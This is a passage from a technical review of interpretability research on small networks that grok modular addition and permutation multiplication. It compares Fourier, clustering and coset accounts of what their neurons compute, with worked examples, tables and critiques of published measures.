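Transformer neurons mostly receive sums of waves, with some products added when attention can vary, so the evidence does not support a sharp division of transformers into clocks and pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues state that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. Their theorem cannot establish this, because it assumes that neurons receive only sums. The claim depends on their measurements, which show that pure clocks are at least uncommon in the networks they examined.

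### Square waves in ReLU networks

Swaroop found the square-wave input weights mentioned earlier in MLPs with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and no attention. The networks were trained on 30% of the pairs with modulus 97, and the results were consistent across 15 random seeds. Most weights were near a fixed high or low level, with intermediate values only where the wave changed sign.

This makes the neuron behave almost like a switch. The biases are near zero, so the neuron is active when both weights are high and inactive when both are low. When one is high and the other low, they roughly cancel. An ideal neuron of this kind is active for a quarter of all pairs. About 76% of the variance in its activation map is at the base frequency, so it would fail the 85% cutoff that Nanda and colleagues used, even though its input weights are perfectly regular.

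The trained weights are better described as waves with flattened tops and steep sides than as perfect square waves. In a square wave, the harmonics at three and five times the base frequency have magnitudes of 33% and 20% of the base. In Swaroop's wider networks, these reached about 22% and 7%, while the other harmonics were at 4% to 6%.

Swaroop also compared the strongest frequencies in each neuron's weights for a, for b and for the candidate answers. All three matched in 95.94% of neurons, and in every neuron above the periodicity cutoff. If the three frequencies were independent and spread evenly over the 48 possibilities, they would match in about 0.04% of neurons.

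The phases match as well. For neurons above the cutoff,

φ_out ≈ φₐ + φ_b,

with a correlation of 0.9986. This is the relation that addition requires. If the inputs are waves with phases φₐ and φ_b, the part of the activation that depends on the sum is proportional to cos(w(a + b) − φₐ − φ_b), plus harmonics. Output weights with phase φₐ + φ_b therefore give the largest contribution, on average, to the candidate c = a + b.

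Swaroop found the phase relation with ReLU and three other activation functions (GELU, SiLU and squaring), but found square waves only with ReLU. With tanh, the relation held only up to a shift of half a turn. Gated layers, which multiply two projections of the input, are a separate case.

To test how much of the solution the frequencies and phases contain, Swaroop rebuilt the networks from them. Each neuron kept its dominant frequency and its three phases, but ideal waves of equal strength replaced all the weights, and the biases became zero. The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs, with cosine output weights in both rebuilt versions:

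| Source of the frequencies and phases | Trained network | Rebuilt with square input waves | Rebuilt with cosine input waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 99.98% | 99.92% | 99.96% |
| When the network first fits its training data | 0.00% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| End of training, with 30% of labels corrupted | 0.40% | 95.8% | 94.3% |

The second row comes from before grokking, when the trained network got almost every held-out pair wrong. Its weights already contained most of the frequencies and phases needed for a working solution. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1% accuracy, which is chance level, so the rebuilding alone does not create the accuracy. The small gap between the last two columns suggests that frequencies and phases matter more than the exact shape of the wave.

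Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network has already encoded. A more cautious reading is that someone who knows the algorithm can recover its settings from the weights. Rebuilding the network keeps only the dominant frequency and makes all neurons equally strong. When Swaroop kept the trained strengths and biases, the accuracy of networks rebuilt from early checkpoints fell from 67–86% to 37–63%, depending on the label noise and the wave shapes. The early networks had useful frequencies and phases, but not yet in the right proportions.

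### Grokked and steadily trained networks

Manning-Coe and colleagues tested whether periodic neurons are specific to grokking or also appear in networks that generalise without a delay. They trained ReLU MLPs on addition modulo 113, keeping the data, architecture and regularisation the same and changing only the scale of the initial weights. Large initial weights produced grokking, while small ones produced steady learning.

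Both kinds of network had neurons concentrated on single frequencies. The mean inverse participation ratio was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning, so the steadily trained neurons were, if anything, slightly more concentrated. A pure wave would give ½, so a mean above that suggests that the calculation also included something else, such as the constant term. The comparison between the two means is therefore more informative than their absolute values.

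Nanda and colleagues' results suggest the same. Their transformers that generalised without a delay still used two to four key frequencies, and a single wave in a + b explained on average 94% to 99% of the variance in the weighted sums of neurons. For networks that trained on 40% and 50% of the pairs and grokked, the averages were 83% and 85%, with wide variation between the sums. This comparison is less controlled because the amount of data also changed.

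A clean spectrum is therefore not evidence that a network grokked. Manning-Coe and colleagues also found that with stronger weight decay and small initial weights, they could delete 95% of a network's weights with a 5% drop in accuracy, but the mean inverse participation ratio, a measure of periodicity, was almost ten times lower in this regime. They interpret this as a breakdown of the Fourier representation. Alternatively, many neurons may have shrunk to almost nothing, which would lower the mean because it gives the noise in inactive neurons the same weight as the signal in active ones.

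### Transformers and MLPs

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) compared architectures by taking the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix after grokking on addition modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies contained 98.5% of the energy in a transformer, 74.7% in an MLP with GELU and 75.6% in an MLP with ReLU. The figure would be about 10% in a large random matrix. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention promotes sparsity in the frequency domain.

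The experiment cannot isolate the effect of attention. It used one seed per network, and the transformer and the MLPs were trained with different optimisers and very different weight decay. The transformer's top five also included frequency zero, the constant term, while the MLPs' did not.

More importantly, these are measurements of embeddings, not neurons. An embedding with five frequencies could feed neurons that each respond to one of them or neurons that each mix all five. A layer can also contain many frequencies even when each neuron has only one dominant frequency. Nearly all of Swaroop's neurons have one dominant frequency, but these frequencies are spread roughly evenly over all 48, so the layer's five strongest frequencies would contain only about a tenth of its energy. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron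 in a 1,024-neuron network trained on every pair also had a single frequency, and that all the frequencies were about equally common.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* found that networks without attention relied on a small set of input frequencies for addition modulo 31, so the absence of attention does not by itself explain why some networks use every frequency. The studies also differ in width, modulus and training method, and no experiment has varied these one at a time while counting the frequencies.

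Manir and Rupa also call sparse Fourier representations a universal property of networks that grok modular addition. Earlier results contradict this, at least for embeddings. Nanda and colleagues trained some transformers with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead of weight decay. These networks grokked and reached at least 99.6% test accuracy, but their embeddings had Gini coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.26. One-layer networks trained with weight decay on the same modulus had coefficients of 0.62 to 0.80.

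Zhong and colleagues measured how close the four main components of each embedding were to pure waves. Of their transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer passed a strict cutoff of 99.5%, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest may still be periodic, because a component that mixes two frequencies would fail this test. Others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves. The comparison of clocks and pizzas covers only the networks that passed.

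### Periodicity that the network may not use

A frequency can be visible in a network's spectrum and contribute little to its answers. The embedding of Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network had six circles, all visible in its spectrum. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave only 16.7%. Finding out which circles mattered required a test that removed some of them.

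A neuron's activation map may be perfectly periodic even if the neuron has little effect on the logits, because its output weights are close to zero or other neurons cancel its contribution. Output weights at the matching frequency are stronger evidence that the network uses the periodic structure, since they show a route from the neuron to the logits. But Swaroop's networks had matching frequencies and phases even when label noise kept their accuracy below 1%. These measurements can show that a network has periodic structure of the right form for addition, but showing that its answers depend on that structure requires an intervention.

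## Grouping activations by input class

Researchers use "clustering" to mean grouping inputs by class, sorting neurons into groups that respond alike, or checking whether the activation vectors of one class lie close together. The same network can look strongly clustered under one procedure and hardly clustered under another.

### Three meanings of clustering

To group inputs, the analyst gives each pair (a, b) a class, usually its sum modulo p. The variance of one neuron's activations then splits into a part between classes, which is the variance of the class averages, and a part within classes. The natural statistic is the between-class share,

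η² = [Σ (φ(c) − m)² / p] / [Σ (f(a, b) − m)² / p²],

where φ(c) is the class average for sum c, f(a, b) is the activation and m is the neuron's overall mean. The share is 1 if the activation depends only on the class, and 0 if every class has the same average. Random activations have an expected share of 0.9% when the analyst uses all pairs modulo 113. With only the 3,830 or so training pairs of the standard model, this rises to 2.9%, because each average then covers about 34 pairs instead of 113.

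To group neurons, the analyst needs a measure of how similarly two neurons respond. The correlation between their activations is an obvious choice, but it depends on phase. Two waves of the same frequency have a correlation equal to the cosine of their phase difference, so it is zero for neurons a quarter turn apart, even though they belong to the same frequency group. Comparing power spectra avoids this problem:

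similarity(i, j) = Σ Pᵢ(k)Pⱼ(k) / √(Σ Pᵢ(k)² · Σ Pⱼ(k)²).

Two pure waves score 1 if they have the same frequency and 0 otherwise. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use the simplest version of this idea and put neurons that share a frequency into one cluster. There may be no natural way to divide such a cluster further. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) studied a network of 128 squaring neurons and found phases all around the circle, with no separate families.

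The remaining procedure uses whole activation vectors, each of which lists every neuron's activation for one input. In neural collapse, the activation vectors for all training inputs of a class become nearly identical. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) describes a standard measure of this, NC1, which is the average squared distance between an activation vector and its class mean, divided by the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean. NC1 is zero when collapse is complete.

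Both distances are sums over neurons, so for a single neuron and classes of equal size, NC1 equals (1 − η²)/η², where η² is the between-class share. The squaring neuron discussed earlier has a between-class share of 40%, which gives an NC1 of 1.5. A layer of such neurons with evenly spaced phases has the same NC1, which is far from collapse, yet the network gets every sum right because the unwanted terms cancel in the output. A network can therefore solve the task perfectly without its neuron activations clustering by class.

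### How the choice of classes affects the result

The analyst chooses the classes, and different choices give very different pictures of the same neuron. These are the between-class shares of three idealised neurons under four groupings:

| Classes | (cos wa + cos wb)² | ReLU(cos wa + cos wb) | ReLU(cos w(a + b)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same a + b | 40% | 11% | 100% |
| Same a − b | 40% | 11% | 0% |
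| Same a | 10% | 38% | 0% |
| Same b | 10% | 38% | 0% |

The middle column describes the kind of neuron that transformers mostly seem to have. Grouping this neuron's activations only by a + b would show a modest effect of the sum, far above chance. Grouping them only by a would show a larger effect, and might lead someone to conclude that the neuron encodes the first number. Testing several groupings shows that the neuron mostly carries separate information about the two numbers.

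Coarser classes can hide a neuron's structure. Suppose an analyst divides the sums modulo 113 into six blocks of consecutive values (0 to 18, 19 to 37 and so on). For a pure wave in a + b at frequency 14, only about 1.5% of the variance lies between these blocks, because each block covers more than two full cycles. Six blocks that group the sums by their phase in the wave would capture 91%.

A class average also hides differences within the class. For pairs with sum c, the ReLU neuron in the middle column receives

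cos wa + cos w(c − a) = 2 cos(wc/2) · cos(wa − wc/2).

With c fixed, this is a wave in a that is positive about half the time. The neuron therefore outputs zero for about half the pairs in every class, and only the height of the wave depends on the sum. For c = 0, the average activation is 0.64, the highest of any class, but the standard deviation is 0.77 and individual activations range from 0 to 2. The neuron does not respond to about half the pairs in this class, even though a plot of class averages would make it look like a detector of sums near zero.

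### How a periodic neuron sorts residues

McCracken and colleagues propose a way to choose classes that suit the neuron. They illustrate it by comparing the wave cos(2π · 11a/n) for the moduli n = 66 and n = 67.

With n = 66, the wave repeats every six steps. Residues with the same remainder modulo 6 get the same value, so the 66 residues fall into six blocks of eleven, which are exact cosets. If the wave is the neuron's whole input, the neuron is active after ReLU for remainders 5, 0 and 1.

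With n = 67, no two residues are at the same point on the circle, because 11 and 67 have no common factor. The blocks become approximate:

| Residue a | Value for modulus 66 | Value for modulus 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.892 |
| 60 | 1.000 | 0.592 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| 3 | −1.000 | −0.999 |

Residues 0, 6 and 12 still get almost the same value. But the differences accumulate, and by residue 60 the value is closer to residue 1's than to residue 0's, and no gap separates one class from the next.

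The step size d is the change in a that moves the wave by the smallest possible angle. When f and n have no common factor, d is the number that satisfies f · d = 1 modulo n. For f = 11 and n = 67, it is 61, because 11 × 61 = 671, which is one more than 10 × 67. Adding 61 modulo 67 is the same as subtracting 6, which explains why multiples of 6 are close together in the table. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset around a residue c as

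{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}.

The wave in the example is positive within 16 steps of zero in either direction, so its approximate coset contains 33 of the 67 residues. If f and n have a common factor, the definition first merges the residues that get identical values, which recovers exact cosets. Relabelling the residues in order of d makes a wave of any frequency look like a wave of frequency 1 (or a shorter cycle if there is a common factor). McCracken and colleagues used this relabelling to compare neurons from an MLP and the published clock and pizza networks, and the relabelled neurons looked alike.

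### Simple neurons and the approximate Chinese remainder theorem

The theory assumes what McCracken and colleagues call simple neurons. A simple neuron has one frequency f and two shifts, s_A and s_B, and its weights are

- from the first number: cos(2πf(a − s_A)/n)
- from the second number: cos(2πf(b − s_B)/n)
- to candidate answer c: α cos(2πf(c − s_A − s_B)/n), where α is positive.

The output shift is the sum of the input shifts, as in Swaroop's measurements. The neuron fires strongly when a is a few steps from s_A and b is a few steps from s_B, and it then raises the logits of candidates a few steps from s_A + s_B.

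McCracken and colleagues compare the network's use of several frequencies to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each frequency raises the scores of the candidates in an approximate coset, and the right answer is the candidate whose score they all raise. In the earlier example of 100 + 50 modulo 113, candidate 29 is one step from the right answer, 37, at frequency 14, but 54 steps away at frequency 35, almost on the opposite side of the circle.

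They also estimate how many frequencies this takes. If the logits are equally weighted sums of cosines at m random frequencies, and m is slightly above the natural logarithm of n, there is about a 50% chance that every wrong candidate scores at least 0.156m below the right one. For n = 113 the logarithm is 4.7, and the standard model uses five frequencies. This match is only suggestive, because the derivation replaces cosines with an approximation that is accurate only near their peaks.

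According to the central theorem, simple neurons in the first layer activate on an approximate coset containing the correct answer. This rules out very little, because the definition allows up to n steps in each direction, and an approximate coset can therefore contain half of the residues or all of them. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. Approximate cosets usefully describe what a periodic neuron groups together, but the evidence that networks work this way comes from how well waves fit the neurons' activations. The claim that clocks, pizzas and MLPs all use one abstract algorithm also rules out little, since almost any network with periodic neurons at several frequencies would fit the template.

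### Fits by layer and depth

McCracken and colleagues tested the fit in networks with one to four layers, across a grid of learning rates and weight decays with ten random seeds at each setting. They replaced each neuron's input with the fitted waves and checked whether the network still had 100% test accuracy. They counted a setting as passing only if all ten networks kept that accuracy.

In MLPs, sums of a wave in a and a wave in b were enough to fit neurons at every depth, and a large part of the grid passed. The fits for later layers can use every frequency that appears in the first layer, so a later neuron may mix several. But each fit has only a few coefficients per frequency, while an activation map has thousands of entries, so the fit would fail on a neuron without periodic structure.

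Transformers followed the same pattern only in the first layer. Describing their later layers also required waves in a + b. In two-layer transformers, the share of second-layer neurons best described without these waves approached 100% in only a small part of the grid of training settings. Grouping inputs by their sum should therefore reveal more in a transformer's later layers than in its first.

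McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each architecture at each of four widths on addition modulo 59. With 512 neurons, some neurons had a small second frequency, which faded as the width increased to 16,384. The standard model also has 512 neurons, 79 of which did not pass the cutoff. Second frequencies may explain some of these failures.

The number of frequency groups depends on the network's architecture. MLPs with a single hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and no embedding learned about n/2 frequencies, nearly all of them. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, with the width and training settings unchanged, greatly reduced that number. This accounts for at least part of the difference between Swaroop's networks, which used every frequency, and the standard model. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the number falls.

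### Within-class variance during grokking

If activation vectors of the same class bunch together when a network generalises, the bunching might explain grokking. Sakamoto and Sato argue that it does. They prove an upper bound on the probability that a network mistakes class c for class k,

1 / (1 + m²/V),

where V is the variance of the activation vectors within class c, and m is the distance from the class mean to the boundary between the two classes, provided that the mean is on the correct side. As V shrinks, so does the bound. They also prove that, under assumptions about the network's shape and initial weights, the variance within classes can take much longer to fall than the training loss. The time needed grows in inverse proportion to the weight decay.

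The main experiment used a four-layer MLP and 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with initial weights eight times the usual size to produce grokking. The within-class variance, rescaled by the length of the longest activation vector, fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted its training data. Stronger weight decay made the variance fall and test accuracy rise earlier. The link was weaker in a small transformer that was trained on the same kind of images and did not grok. Its test accuracy followed NC1, which also accounts for the separation between classes, but did not follow the rescaled variance.

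Sakamoto and Sato leave modular arithmetic out of their study because its answers have an order, which makes the task more like regression. A network trained on abstract symbols starts with no order among the answers, but it learns a solution that places them on circles. The bound is also uninformative for that kind of solution. In the layer of squaring neurons with an NC1 of 1.5, it is at least 0.6 for each wrong answer. The bounds for all 112 wrong answers add up to more than 60, although the true error rate is zero, so low within-class variance can guarantee accuracy but isn't necessary for it.

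Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, did study modular arithmetic. They trained transformers with two layers on half of the pairs for a million steps, with three random seeds. For every two classes, their measure divides the spread within the classes by the squared distance between the class means, and then adds up the results:

NCC = Σ (V_c + V_c′) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²), summed over all c ≠ c′.

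A low value means tight, well-separated clusters. The measure started to fall while the networks were memorising, then fell sharply when they began to generalise.

To test whether clustering is necessary, Han and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 with an extra loss term that rewarded spreading each class out. The clustering measure, which is higher when classes are less clustered, rose throughout most of training, while training and validation accuracy were unaffected. This result is good evidence that image classifiers can generalise without clustering. The experiment did not test transformers on modular arithmetic, for which the evidence concerns only timing.

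In both studies, clustering increases when generalisation arrives, but they differ on whether it starts earlier. They used different tasks, architectures and measures, so the timing results do not directly contradict each other. Both studies measured clustering on training examples, which a network can cluster just by memorising their labels. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, had already distinguished collapse on training data from collapse on new data. In their image experiments, training examples often collapsed but test examples did not. They also point out that a network could collapse its training data perfectly and still give random answers to new inputs.

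The whole table of inputs is available for modular addition, so an analyst can calculate NC1 separately for training pairs and held-out pairs. A low value on only the training pairs would indicate memorisation, while a low value on both would indicate that the network represents the sum.

### Compression, rings and clusters

Activation vectors can also become simpler by occupying fewer directions, without forming clusters. Mehendale and Chopra tracked this on addition modulo 97 in a one-layer transformer much like the standard model and in a separate MLP with 128 squaring neurons. They mainly measured effective rank, which estimates how many directions a weight matrix uses, accounting for their relative strengths.

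Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 transformers with the standard weight decay, and 29 grokked. These 29 all fitted their training data within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. On average, the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the neurons fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached that accuracy. Limiting the rank from the start did not make networks grok sooner than control networks with the same factorised weights but no limit. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause.

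After grokking, keeping only the strongest 17 or so directions of the 512 neurons' activations preserved 99% of test accuracy. The output weight matrix needed only about nine directions, probably because the activations contain strong waves that depend on *a* alone or *b* alone, which the output weights discard.

The controls also show that rising periodicity does not reliably indicate grokking. The inverse participation ratio of the transformer's embedding rose before grokking, but it also rose in all seven transformers that never grokked. In the MLPs, the ratio for the input weights rose even in networks trained on random labels.

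For one transformer, Mehendale and Chopra also plotted the logits. The first two principal components, the directions of greatest variance, accounted for 86% of the total, and nearby classes formed clumps. When they projected the logits onto the strongest frequency, 41, the points formed a ring ordered by 41(a + b) mod 97. Neighbouring sums on this ring differ by 26, because 41 × 26 is one less than a multiple of 97. A clump of neighbouring classes on such a ring is therefore an approximate coset.

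For the squaring neurons of the separate MLP, however, the first two principal components held only 7.5% of the variance before squaring and 12.2% after it, and neither plot showed a ring. The neurons still had periodic structure, with an average inverse participation ratio of 0.46, close to the 0.5 of a pure wave. But the layer used about 45 of the 48 frequencies, so no two directions could hold much of the variance. The transformer's embedding had most of its power at about four frequencies.

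Principal components can mislead even when there are few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues re-examined the irregular curves that Zhong and colleagues had found in some embeddings. They found that the two plotted components came from different frequencies. Plotting a wave of one frequency against a wave of another gives a looping Lissajous curve, even though each frequency forms a circle in its own plane. Choosing the plotted directions by frequency avoids this.

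Measures based on whole vectors have an advantage over those based on single neurons when comparing networks. Rotating the axes changes every neuron's between-class share but leaves distances between activation vectors, and therefore NC1, unchanged. Mehendale and Chopra fed the activations of one grokked MLP into the output weights of another and got 1% accuracy, which is chance. Accuracy was 96% after they rotated the activations to match the second network, so the two networks had learned much the same representation even though their individual neurons did not match.

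Common statistics can make a ring look like a set of clusters. Cutting an evenly filled circle into four equal arcs puts 81% of the variance between the arcs, and six arcs capture 91%. An algorithm told to find six clusters would report a good fit, even though the arcs could start anywhere on the circle. A single neuron's activations can also look clustered. A cosine spends 29% of its cycle in the outermost tenth of its range, so a histogram of its values has two peaks, which are easy to mistake for two classes.

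Comparing the moduli 66 and 67 suggests that varying the number of groups is a better test. At frequency 11, the residues modulo 66 occupy only six points on the circle, so six groups capture all the variance. Modulo 67, six groups capture about 91%, eight capture 95%, and the share keeps rising with no clear point at which to stop adding groups.

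## Permutation groups: the same neurons explained in two ways

Periodic neurons can sort residues modulo a prime only into approximate cosets. Permutation groups have exact cosets, so a neuron can take the same value on every member of a coset. Two research teams trained the same kind of network to multiply permutations but disagreed about what its neurons compute. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) relied mainly on spectra and concluded that the network multiplies matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) grouped each neuron's inputs by coset and concluded that the network tests which cosets the answer belongs to.

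### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation is a reordering of a fixed set of objects. The group S₅ contains the 120 permutations of five objects, and S₆ contains the 720 permutations of six. We can write a permutation as a list, so (2 1 3) has 2 in its first position. To multiply a by b, each entry of a serves as a position to look up in b:

(ab)(i) = b(a(i)).

For example, (2 1 3)(3 2 1) = (2 3 1). The left list starts with 2, so the first entry of the product is the second entry of the right list, which is also 2. Reversing the order gives (3 1 2), so order matters, unlike in modular addition. The network receives a and b and has to predict ab. For S₅, there are 14,400 such pairs.

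A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In S₃, the permutations that leave 1 in first place, (1 2 3) and (1 3 2), form a subgroup called H₁. Multiplying all its members by the same permutation gives a coset. Putting H₁ on the left of the product gives the right cosets, each containing the permutations with the same first entry: {(1 2 3), (1 3 2)}, {(2 1 3), (2 3 1)} and {(3 1 2), (3 2 1)}. Putting H₁ on the right gives the left cosets, each containing the permutations with 1 in the same position. In S₅, the corresponding subgroup has 24 members and five cosets of each kind.

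A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The most familiar one uses permutation matrices. The matrix for a permutation a has a 1 in row i and column a(i) for each i, and zeros elsewhere. All of these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged, so the representation splits into a trivial part, which assigns the number 1 to every permutation, and a remainder. For S₃, the remainder consists of 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle. It cannot be split further, so it is called irreducible. The counterpart for S₅ uses 4 × 4 matrices and is called the standard representation. The sign representation assigns +1 to even permutations, which take an even number of swaps to produce, and −1 to odd ones.

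The group Fourier transform uses irreducible representations in place of frequencies. For a function f on the group and a representation ρ with d × d matrices, it computes the matrix

f̂(ρ) = Σ f(g)ρ(g), with g running over the whole group.

For S₅, the power at ρ is d times the sum of the squared entries of f̂(ρ), divided by 120². The group has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions d = 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the powers of the six nontrivial ones add up to the variance of f. Each representation accounts for d² of the 120 dimensions of the function space, so a random function has about 13% of its power (16/120) in the standard representation, which has d = 4. For addition modulo p, each frequency k has one representation, whose matrices are rotations by 2πka/p, and the powers form the ordinary Fourier spectrum.

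### The matrix account

The network has no attention. It has a separate embedding for each of the two permutations and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, so each neuron receives a sum L(a) + R(b). Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such a network solves the task in three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
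3. The output weights give each candidate c the score tr ρ(abc⁻¹), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c.

This score, the character of abc⁻¹, is highest when c = ab. For modular addition it equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

The spectra fitted the proposal well. In the main S₅ network, the standard representation accounted for 93% of both embedding matrices and the sign representation for the other 7%. The characters of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. The neurons formed groups much like frequency groups. Of the 128 neurons, 119 responded only to the standard representation and 7 only to the sign representation, while 2 were never active.

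Chughtai and colleagues then divided each group's activation variance into parts that depend on ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab):

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The share that depends on the product was also small in the other groups. It averaged between 8% and 17% for MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, two of them modular addition. This is close to the 11% calculated earlier for a neuron that receives one wave in a and one in b.

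Ablations showed that the network's performance depends on the small share of the activations that comes from ρ(ab). Removing the parts that depend on ρ(a) or ρ(b) left the loss unchanged. Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab) part raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the sign representation's ρ(ab) part raised it only to 0.0009. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activations with the exact entries of ρ(ab), the loss fell by 70%.

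These results are strong evidence that the layer contains the matrix of the product and that the output depends on it. They don't show how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how the neurons do this only for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

### The coset account

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆ with the same architecture. They noticed the cosets while plotting histograms of neurons' values before ReLU. For one neuron, L(a) was nearly constant on each of the six cosets of a subgroup with 20 members. For almost all the other neurons, it was also nearly constant on each coset of some subgroup.

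The simplest example uses the even permutations, which form a subgroup with two cosets, even and odd. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron whose left input is +1 for even and −1 for odd permutations, and whose right input has the opposite signs:

| a | b | Input to ReLU | Activation | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
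| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

The product is always odd when the neuron is active. If the neuron is inactive, three cases remain, and the product is even in two of them. A second neuron with all its input signs reversed is active in the third case, where the product is odd.

Knowing whether the product is even only halves the number of candidates, so the network needs other subgroups too. Take a neuron that uses H₁ for the left permutation and H₅, the permutations that leave 5 in fifth place, for the right one. Its left input depends only on the first entry of a, and its right input depends only on the position of 5 in b:

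| k | Left input if a(1) = k | Right input if b(k) = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The first entry of the product is b(a(1)), so it is 5 exactly when a(1) is the position of 5 in b. The neuron's two inputs then come from the same row of the table and cancel. Otherwise, their sum is nonzero. For example, if a starts with 2 and b has 5 in fourth position, the neuron receives 2 + 2 = 4 and is active, and the product does not start with 5.

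There are 25 combinations of rows, all equally common. In 5 of them the inputs cancel, in 10 the total is positive, and in 10 it is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. If the neuron is active, the product therefore can't start with 5, but if it is inactive, the product may or may not start with 5. Adding the output of a neuron with the opposite signs gives the absolute value of the total, which is zero only for products that start with 5. These 24 permutations form both a right coset of H₁ and a left coset of H₅.

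Similar neurons can test whether any given position holds any given entry. The 25 tests for S₅ together determine the whole permutation, and Stander and colleagues found output weights that used the neurons in almost exactly this way.

### Measuring coset concentration

To find each neuron's subgroup, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆ for the one with the lowest value of

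C_H(f) = Σ Var(f on one coset) / Var(f), summed over the cosets of H.

Here f is either L or R. If f is constant on every coset, the score is 0. The paper interprets a score of 1 or more as a sign that grouping by coset does not reduce the variance at all. That would be correct if the formula averaged over the cosets, but it sums over them, so a random function scores roughly the number of cosets. For a subgroup with 20 members, which has six cosets, a random function's expected score is about 5.7.

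The published numbers confirm that the score is a sum. Partway through training, the neuron that led to the discovery had a score of 2.96, whereas an average cannot exceed 1. Dividing by six gives 0.49, so about half of the variance was already between cosets. The cutoff of 1 is also stricter for subgroups with more cosets. It allows 50% of the variance to be within cosets when there are two, but only 10% when there are ten.

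This makes little difference to the main finding. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority scored below 10⁻⁶, which is close to zero under either formula. The neuron that scored 2.96 had a score below 10⁻⁵ by the end of training.

Stander and colleagues also showed that the networks can do without their less concentrated neurons, the ones that did not fit. When they deleted all neurons with scores of 1 or more, accuracy was unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. With a cutoff of 10⁻⁵, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons, and median accuracy was still 100%.

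### Why the spectra fit both accounts

The coset account also predicts the sparse spectra. The H₁/H₅ neuron's left input depends only on a(1), so it is a weighted sum of the entries in the first row of a's permutation matrix. Permutation matrices contain only the trivial and standard representations, so once the mean is subtracted, all of the input's variance is in the standard representation, whatever five values the neuron assigns to the cosets.

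Multiplying every coset of H by a permutation reorders the cosets, and each reordering can be written as a permutation matrix. Stander and colleagues prove the general result that any function constant on the cosets can have power only in the irreducible representations that these matrices contain.

The variance table does not distinguish between the two accounts either. For the ideal sign neuron, a, b and ab each explain exactly one third of the variance. For the ideal H₁/H₅ neuron, they explain 38.8%, 38.8% and 11.8%, with 10.6% left over. These figures are close to the 39.6%, 37.1%, 11.3% and 12.1% that Chughtai and colleagues measured for standard neurons.

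Even the evidence that the layer contains ρ(ab) has a second explanation. The product's permutation matrix has a 1 in row 1, column 5 exactly when the product starts with 5. Because this matrix is the product of the matrices of a and b, that happens when the column of the 1 in the first row of a's matrix has the same number as the row of the 1 in the fifth column of b's matrix, which is the match the neuron tests. A layer with enough coset neurons therefore contains the matrix of the product, even though no part of it carries out a general matrix multiplication.

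The logits also look the same under both explanations. For the standard representation, the character of abc⁻¹ equals the number of positions in which ab and c have the same entry, minus 1. A network that counts the cosets shared by the product and each candidate therefore produces logits that follow the character. The right answer gets 4, and a candidate that differs from it by one swap gets 2.

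The two descriptions are still not equivalent. A random linear combination of the 16 matrix entries of the standard representation would have a perfectly sparse spectrum but would generally take a different value for each of the 120 permutations. The trained neurons' constancy on cosets therefore cannot be inferred from their sparse spectra alone.

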